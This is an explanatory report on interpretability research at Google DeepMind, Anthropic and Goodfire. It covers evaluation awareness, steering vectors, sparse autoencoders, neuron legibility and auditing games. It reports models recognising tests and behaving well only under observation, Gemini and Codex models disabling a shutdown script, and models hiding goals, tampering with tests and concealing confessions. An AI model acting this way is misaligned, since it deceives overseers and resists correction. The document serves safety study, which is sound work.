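If G is nine times C, the model must be more than 10 percent confident that the opportunity is real for acting to be worthwhile. Adversarial training deters the model by keeping p below that level. Karnofsky hoped that experiments might eventually let developers say how confident a model could become before it was dangerous. But deterrence fails if the model can reliably tell tests from reality, because p will then be high when the opportunity is real. Deterrence also weakens as the possible gain grows. If G is 999 times C, acting is worthwhile at any confidence above 0.1 percent.

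The value of a lower failure rate also depends on the kind of harm. In the earlier example, covert actions in real use fell from 13 to 3.6 percent. If each one does a small amount of damage, users suffer a little over a quarter as much harm as before, a large benefit even though the tests exaggerated it. But if a single failure would be catastrophic, a failure rate of 0.4 percent over 1,000 independent opportunities still leaves about a 98 percent chance of at least one. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a rate of about 0.001 percent. Partial reductions therefore help most while models have few opportunities to do irreversible damage, or while other safeguards can stop most attempts.

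Training on every failure also uses up independent tests. Karnofsky suggested leaving some temptations unpenalised. A company could place a model in a virtual environment that the model could take over, and commit to spending $10 million running the environment before shutting it down, whatever the model did. A model that sought control would have a reason to take it, and the company would get a warning without teaching the model to avoid the next test. He recognised that a model might still behave well in case later systems rewarded it, though it would be giving up $10 million of resources for a distant and uncertain return.

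## The case for using interpretability only where simpler methods fall short

Process-based training, AI-assisted feedback and adversarial training can all improve a model's behaviour under test, but they don't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. Some researchers would use interpretability only for problems like this one, which better training data can't easily fix. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) makes this case and explains why Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It uses a model's internals only where they work better.

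The team changed direction partly because it thought ambitious interpretability, including its own work on sparse autoencoders, had made too little progress. Most existing tools struggled with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. The models had also become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised about evaluation awareness for years but saw almost none of it before 2025. Once models began to show such behaviour, safety researchers could study it directly.

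### What the view depends on

The team states two premises: its main priority is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, goes well for humanity, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It set the ten-year limit partly because it thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it values work that would be useful by then. But the team would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps and research is slower without feedback. Someone confident that AGI will arrive much later has less reason to hurry, and someone who mainly wants scientific understanding has less need to explain how the work reduces risk.

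The view also assumes that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. The team replies that if they don't, almost all experimental safety research will lose value, and that it is also hard to tell which basic science would carry over.

The team concludes from these premises that the next interpretability researcher will probably do more good by tying the work to safety-relevant tasks on modern models. It wants ambitious interpretability to continue as one bet among several. The claim about the next researcher rests on the team's impression that many people in the field enjoy curiosity-driven science, which leads it to expect too much work of that kind. The team admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

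This also compares two ways of doing interpretability, so it doesn't show that either is a better use of a salary than process-based training or debate. The team does tell researchers to check that a project uses interpretability's particular strengths, and to consider doing something else if it doesn't.

### From a safety problem to a measurable task

Researchers can't yet experiment on the future systems that worry them, so the team works towards a proxy task it can test now. If the problem is that an AI system might be scheming against its developers, an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, could be to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The proxy task could then be to give a model organism a known goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told the goal can find it. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they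 had moved closer to the North Star.

A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, which the team supervised, followed this pattern. Training data sometimes contain a misleading cue that is impractical to remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The intermediate goal was to control what a model learns from such data. In the stand-in task, every training example contained the cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed. During training, the method that worked deletes the directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts.

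The ban on changing the data made this a good problem for interpretability researchers. In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes "just get better data" as an extremely strong baseline for any attempt to shape training through a model's internals. If better data would solve the problem, a developer has no reason to rebuild its training system around activations.

Once a task is in place, the team recommends a few days of prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing before anything more elaborate. The order matters because the methods differ so much in cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a model's reasoning takes two days and explains a strange behaviour 40 percent of the time, while a detailed study of its internals takes forty days and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The average time spent is:

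reasoning first: 2 + 0.6 × 40 = 26 days

internals first: 40 + 0.4 × 2 = 40.8 days

If the two methods succeed independently, using both explains 76 percent of cases in either order, but starting with the quicker one takes a third less time. This calculation assumes that researchers can tell when the quicker method has failed. If the model's reasoning suggests a plausible but wrong explanation, they will stop before examining the model's internals.

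### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example of a problem that did require examining a model's internals comes from Anthropic. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

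The usual remedy is to make the tests more realistic. That is difficult to keep up, because models can recognise text that another language model wrote, which rules out most cheap ways of producing tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector instead. Researchers typically build one from a pair of prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, here whether the situation is a test. They record the activations h that each prompt produces at some layer of the network and take the difference:

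v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that doesn't)

While the model works on the real evaluation, they subtract a multiple of this vector from its activations:

h′ = h − αv

The number α sets how strongly a vector steers the model. Lindsey's team used a vector from a single pair of prompts to weaken the model's awareness of being tested, and misalignment appeared roughly 8 percent of the time. Vectors from sparse autoencoders did no better, although Nanda's team would have expected them to.

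The 8 percent is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, and Google DeepMind considers today's alignment tests contrived. The steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour as well as the concept of a test, and subtracting it could then cause misbehaviour that the model would never have shown. Nanda's team doubts that this happened but says researchers have to check for it. One check would be to subtract the same vector where the model already shows no sign of suspecting a test. If the model behaves worse there too, the subtraction is doing more than suppressing its awareness of a test.

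The choice of vector matters for the same reason. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, perhaps because it still believed it was being tested. Researchers who kept trying vectors until they saw misbehaviour would select vectors that cause it. They should therefore choose a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of being tested, and only then measure misalignment.

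Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better, either. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being scored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. A laboratory that can observe its deployed models therefore has another way to find out how misleading its tests are, without access to activations. Steering is most useful where a laboratory can't observe real use, for example before a model is released.

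### Gemini and the shutdown script

Nanda's team investigated another alarming result without using any white-box tools. A model solves math problems in a computer terminal, using a command to request each new one. Before finishing the set, it learns that its next request will cause it to be shut down. The terminal also contains the shutdown script, which models sometimes disable. Some do so even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looks like an instinct for self-preservation.

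White-box methods would have been expensive on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the researchers first read its reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, and they ended the investigation there. The same kind of clarification had stopped the cheating in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment.

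The changed prompt is better evidence than the reasoning alone because it tested the prediction that a model determined to survive would have kept resisting at least some of the time. But a model with a mild preference for staying on that gives way to clear orders would also have complied, so the experiment rules out only a strong drive to survive.

The explanation doesn't cover every model. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in coding, occasionally resist shutdown even with the clarified instruction. Google DeepMind's team suspects that disabling a script resembles the puzzles these models learned to solve. Simpler methods haven't settled the question, and the team can't investigate further because only OpenAI has access to the models' weights.

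Taken together, the two examples show that a grant for pragmatic interpretability can pay for very different work. The team sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to explain behaviour:

| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses internals | Tracing what drove a model's decision | Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, running probes as monitors |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Reading Gemini's reasoning and changing its prompt | Ordinary training and testing |

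The team used to work only on explaining behaviour through internals, but now accepts any work that involves explaining behaviour or studying internals. The Gemini study wouldn't count as interpretability under a definition that requires looking inside the model. The team's case therefore rests partly on its belief that interpretability researchers are unusually good at investigating why a model did something, by whatever means, and that this skill is scarce among those who build leading models. It concedes that the relative supply of skills is hard to judge. A funder persuaded by this argument should hire researchers with this skill and let them choose their tools.

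The companion post also proposes goals that incomplete tools can reach. One is to determine, when a model puts a security flaw into important code, whether it was scheming or made a mistake. Developers need to know because only scheming would justify raising the alarm. Explaining one such incident is much easier than ruling out scheming altogether.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later Anthropic described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun research that describes a model's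 thinking at different levels of abstraction.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about the need for interpretability. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs to find out why and explain it publicly. Such investigations often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Anthropic also wants to anticipate how its training will shape future models. Lindsey expects reading a model's outputs and reasoning to become less effective, citing findings from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

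The team now works on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its root causes. It still does some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. It recently improved a tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original version averaged measurements from many positions in a text, and some were noisy enough to spoil the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into clusters, fitted each cluster separately and learned how much weight to give it, which in practice meant discarding the noisy clusters. The new version more reliably revealed the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the result as preliminary.

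Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent conclusions would be, because Nanda's team credits Lindsey as one of its influences and built its main example on his work. The teams also emphasise different things. The Gemini study succeeded because the model wrote down its confusion, and Lindsey worries that future models won't. Google DeepMind shares this concern and calls the written record fragile. If they are right, researchers who follow the same rule of trying simpler methods first would turn to white-box research for more problems each year.

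### When the stand-in task misleads

Researchers can end up optimizing for a measurable task instead of the goal it stands for. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team's answer is to keep looking for flaws in its own tasks, test methods on different kinds of data, and replace any task that no longer measures progress toward the intermediate goal.

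Even tasks the team admires have such faults. In the best-known hidden-goal experiment, the researchers looking for the goal received a dataset containing a small fraction of plainly suspicious documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which the team doubts would work on a model that was really scheming.

A commenter on the post argued that comparing interpretability with simpler methods on today's models could be misleading. In a prefill attack, researchers force a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. This black-box method was among the best ways of extracting secrets from current models. The commenter thought it works because these models don't check for it, and that more capable ones will. If so, a comparison on today's models would favour a method that will soon stop working. The commenter proposed building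 model organisms that can recognise prefill attacks and repeating the comparison on them.

The reply accepted artificial models for narrow tests of this kind, but doubted that open-ended study of them teaches much about real models, and preferred to study real behaviour where possible. Another remedy, which the team's own rules allow, is to attach conditions to a task. For example, to imitate the study of a system too advanced for people to follow, researchers could forbid themselves to read the model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. The results would be better evidence of the future value of white-box methods than a comparison without such conditions, but funders have few such results to guide them.

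### Whether cheap baselines crowd out understanding

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to judging interpretability by whether it outperforms simpler methods. Interpretability research can be judged on whether it teaches anyone how a model works or on whether it improves a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Yogesh fears that the second standard will replace the first. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but reviewers compare the researchers who do it with those who don't, so only projects that beat the simpler baseline continue. A project that showed how a model represents something but improved no measure would lose its funding.

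Yogesh's example is a tool from Anthropic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Both copies were rewarded according to how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with the tool also beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

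When a model describes an activation, nobody can trace which part of the activation produced which part of the description, and the model may add content that was never there. Yogesh concludes that the tool gives no mechanical explanation and might report thoughts to a safety team that the model being studied never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly addressed the risk of false reports by confirming their audit findings with independent methods. The tool still gives no mechanical explanation, but this matters only to someone who wanted one.

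Google DeepMind had already drawn a distinction between methods and insights that answers part of the objection. Researchers who offer a new method must show that it beats simpler ones, while those who offer an insight mainly have to derive a prediction from it that could turn out false. Work by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, for instance, did not have to beat a simpler method to count as progress. They compared a model trained to reason with its base model and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. If the base model was forced to write "Wait", it could carry on fairly well, which suggested that training had taught the model when to use abilities it already had. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go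 back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The answer is incomplete because the team also requires an insight to be relevant to safety, and thinks most findings about today's models matter only as evidence that a method works. In practice, this means much of the field must still be compared with baselines. Yogesh's worry is therefore reasonable for research whose use nobody can yet name, but less so for research on a known problem such as evaluation awareness.

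Some responses to the post also made the wider complaint that breakthroughs can't be planned. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the post with a history of Venetian glassmaking. Nanda's team grants that the objection might be right and wants some researchers to follow their curiosity. It advises most researchers to set a time limit on such exploration, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they have found. They can extend the limit, but only deliberately and preferably only once.

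The team's best example, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, began instead when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the search. Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success to good judgement and early access to new models, where much is left to discover, and expects few readers to have either advantage. On that defence, the advice applies only to people outside the leading laboratories or new to research, and a laboratory with a strong team and an unstudied model has little reason to impose a two-week limit.

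The case against more ambitious work also depends on how far away a detailed understanding is. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has since claimed that most neurons in large models are already legible. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this result important but overstated. Nanda's team would judge such a method, like any other, by whether it does better on a task that matters.

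## Whether a detailed understanding of large models is within reach

The claimed benefits of interpretability require very different amounts of understanding. Researchers need to understand only a small part of a model to run a probe that flags suspicious requests or to trace the cause of one incident, but they need to understand nearly all of it to certify that it has no hidden goal or to turn it into a program that people can read and edit. The case for putting interpretability first depends heavily on these larger benefits.

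The last part to be understood can matter a great deal. Let p be the chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and u the chance that such a mechanism, if it exists, lies in the part nobody understands. If researchers search everything else, would recognise the mechanism there and find nothing, the remaining chance that the model contains one is:

p × u / (p × u + 1 − p)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance p that a model contains a dangerous mechanism is 10 percent, and that researchers understand 90 percent of the model. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the chance u that it lies in the part they don't understand is 10 percent, and searching the rest cuts the risk to about 1 percent. But dangerous mechanisms may tend to be the hard ones to understand. If u is 50 percent, the same search cuts the risk only to about 5 percent.

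### Concepts that share neurons

A neuron in a network produces one number, which measures how active it is. Researchers first hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for these neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

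Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. One way to picture this is to plot the activity of the two neurons on a graph and draw five arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart, with one arrow for each concept. The network reads a concept by measuring how far the current activity points along its arrow. If only "dog" is active, with a strength of 1, the arrows on either side read cos 72°, or about 0.31, which the network can ignore. But suppose "apple" lies between "dog" and "heart", and those two are active together:

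apple = 2 × cos 72° ≈ 0.62

dog = heart = 1 + cos 144° ≈ 0.19

The network would then mistake a dog and a heart together for an apple. If each concept appears independently in one text in a thousand, this confusion happens only once in a million texts. Superposition therefore causes few errors as long as few concepts are active at once, but it leaves researchers with neurons that mean little on their own.

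### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many readable features from a very small language model.

Researchers start by recording a model's activations on a large amount of text. Each activation x is a list of numbers, and an encoder turns it into a much longer list f, most of which is zero:

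f = ReLU(W·x + b)

W and b are numbers set by training, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each entry in f gives the strength of one feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions d that belong to the active features:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

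S(f) is either the total strength of the features or the number of active ones, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity. Suppose one solution uses 20 features and leaves an error of 0.30, while another uses 100 features and leaves an error of 0.20. If S counts active features and λ is 0.002, their losses are 0.34 and 0.40, so minimizing the loss favors the 20-feature solution. If λ is 0.0005, the losses are 0.31 and 0.25, which favors the 100-feature solution. Finally, a person or another model reads the texts on which each feature is most active and writes a label for it.

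Those labels don't cover the remaining error, x − x̂. Even a small error can matter, because the loss measures the size of what is missing, not its importance to the model's behaviour. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

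### Google DeepMind's test on unfamiliar data

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, and in 2025 they reported a test of whether the tools were useful in practice. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers predicted that a probe restricted to a few good sparse autoencoder features would be less likely to do this, and so would work better on unfamiliar data.

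The experiment used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones from different datasets, including jailbreaks left out of training. Some of the harmless examples contained harmful text but made an innocent request, such as to repeat the text in capital letters. The model was Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model with public weights.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect on unfamiliar data, with an AUROC above 0.999. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features handled the training data and new examples of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what was predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

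Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructions x̂. It scored about 0.002 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder therefore failed to reconstruct some of the information most useful on unfamiliar data.

They were unsure why the prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may not have learned the right ones. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real signs of harm, in which case preferring few features would not favour the real signs. The baseline was also hard to beat because it left almost no room for improvement.

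*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supported this result. It tested many more datasets and found that feature-based probes seldom beat good baselines. The confirmation wasn't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines, described being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

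Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, an early step in the wider change of direction at Google DeepMind. They speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in the method. They argued that the size of the investment made sense only if the tools were going to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They didn't call the method useless, and they still wanted other researchers to study why it fails.

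### What sparse autoencoders did help to find

Sparse autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues spot a fault in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it separated them because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, so the autoencoder also improved the data used to train the competing probe. They doubted that they would have noticed the fault with ordinary probes alone, short of checking the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues, however, used simpler methods to find similar faults.

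InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles, but detectors for some angles seemed to be missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional detectors that filled some of these gaps, and to split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the successes and failures of sparse autoencoders are consistent with each other. Sparse autoencoders may be worse than other tools for acting on a concept that researchers already know, but good for discovering concepts they didn't think to look for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which researchers don't have for a goal they don't suspect. This is a good reason to keep sparse autoencoders for auditing models, though a list of interesting features falls far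 short of a complete account of a model.

### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper suggesting that researchers might learn a lot about a model's reasoning without decoding everything else in the model. It introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words a model is ready to use partway through its computation, even if it never writes them.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each later number in a computation would change if each earlier number changed slightly. The original lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey later improved, averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed conversion for each layer of the network. It shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to use. These words name concepts the model is working with, and aren't simply copied from the input or predicted to come next.

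Anthropic calls these patterns the J-space. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The patterns affect Claude's performance on such tasks even though they are smaller than other patterns in its activations, so a pattern's importance can't be judged by its size alone. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but it lost its more complex abilities.

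The paper draws on a theory that only a small share of what the brain processes becomes available for report and flexible reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assessed the paper's comparison with the brain. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was revising the paper, partly in response to those questions.

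One hope for safety is that a plan to deceive takes several steps of reasoning and so has to pass through the J-space, where researchers could read it. They would then need to understand much less of the model. But most of a model's processing, including grammar, happens outside the J-space, and training might make a habit such as editing tests automatic enough to happen there too. The lens also describes concepts in single words, which may be too crude to distinguish "the tests are faulty, so I should report them" from "the tests are faulty, so I can get away with editing them".

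### The claim that most neurons have one main role

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped write the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. When he looked at its images again, he decided the neuron detects V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. A revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

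Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing in modern models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and grows related branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on Bengali text and on strings of apparently random characters. He translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, and found that they were also "pr" words.

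He and colleagues at Goodfire also audited language models. Neurons in these models can be active in a positive or negative direction. In auditing Qwen3-32B, a large model with public weights, they counted each direction, or "pole", separately.

| Network | What Cammarata examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 307,200 neurons, with the tools of the time | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons, with modern AI tools | About 70% have one main meaning |
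| Qwen3-32B, in 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| InceptionV1, with later improvements to its design | Neurons in the last layer | 99–100% easily interpretable, against almost none in the original |

The figures for GPT-2 XL come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and those for Qwen3-32B from passages of the essay quoted by Zvi. As Zvi points out, the 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable. They come from two very different models, and even the two results for GPT-2 XL may reflect different standards for counting a neuron as understood. Sampling error matters much less, since the 70 percent figure comes from a random sample of 500 and has a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

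The dispute is therefore mostly about what counts as one meaning. Even when a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata treats them as one group because he thinks the network processes them in similar ways. Nanda replied that this definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

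A clever reader can find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a description is more useful if it also predicts new ones. The V-shape description does fairly well on this test, because it covers pool tables and trains as well as the cats and cars that made the neuron famous. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written descriptions in several ways, including by using them to predict when neurons would fire. They also compared neurons with random directions in the network. They concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

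Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, so any blind spots in the lens carry over to their estimate.

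This evidence makes a detailed understanding of large models more plausible than it seemed in 2025, when the main method for untangling them was disappointing its developers. If neurons are usually readable as they are, researchers can study the network directly instead of relying on an approximation that leaves out some of the activation. The evidence doesn't rule out superposition, however. Cammarata's argument about InceptionV1 mainly concerns its later layers, and sparse autoencoders found the missing curve detectors in the early ones.

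### From labelled neurons to a model's goals

Nanda worries more about completeness. He suggested that a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Most pairs never interact in any important way, but a list of neuron labels doesn't show which pairs do.

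The two coding models that stop tampering with tests for different reasons raise the same problem. Both need to recognise test files, expected answers and signs that a person is reviewing the work, so researchers might find neurons with the same labels in both. The models could differ in how those neurons are connected, for instance in whether signs of a reviewer affect the decision to edit a test. To detect this difference, researchers would have to trace how the neurons work together and check that their account predicts what each model does when no reviewer is present.

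Shone and Dunlap's work on facts suggests that such tracing is possible but laborious. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A goal would probably be spread across at least as many neurons, since it affects behaviour in many more situations than a single fact does.

Cammarata thinks the scale of the task also helps. Each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the most important parts. He expects "deception" to break down into smaller components that nobody can name before looking. He calls it "highly speculative" that this could be most of what interpretability needs, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

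Incomplete understanding already has some practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped explain why most of the techniques Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge without removing it. That conclusion required understanding one mechanism well, whereas ruling out hidden goals in a model would require understanding every mechanism that could contain one equally well.

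## Whether a model's internals reveal what its behaviour and written reasoning do not

Interpretability can be worth a year of a researcher's time without fully explaining any model, as long as it finds things that methods requiring less work miss. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which investigators look for a behaviour that others have planted in a model. Those who planted the behaviour know what it is, so they can count how often each tool leads investigators to it.

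In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in training would rate highly, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active sparse autoencoder features was one of the techniques that led teams to the objective.

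The game can't show how much the weights contributed to the apparent success of white-box methods. The teams with the weights could also search the data for suspicious documents, and only one team worked without the weights.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Human teams are hard to recruit and can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings. One behaviour closely resembles test tampering, in that a model given an impossible programming problem writes the answers to the test cases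 into its code and presents the result as a complete solution.

Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations where the model had behaved this way. At this stage the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers collected the confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half the models, this training also penalised the original confessions, which made them more secretive.

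The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change the model's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess identified the planted behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration.

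With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Three simple black-box tools made no difference. One had the model continue a plain text with no chat formatting, another had it write the user's next message, and the third forced it to begin its answer with chosen words. When a helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool and returned all the results together, the success rate rose to 58.0 percent for text completion, 53.2 percent for user messages and 51.6 percent for forced openings. These versions were the best three tools in the study.

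None of the five white-box tools did as well. The strongest were activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and a steering vector derived from prompts that elicit confessions. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The logit lens treats an activation partway through the computation as if it were the last one and shows which words it would make most likely. The average effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

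| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

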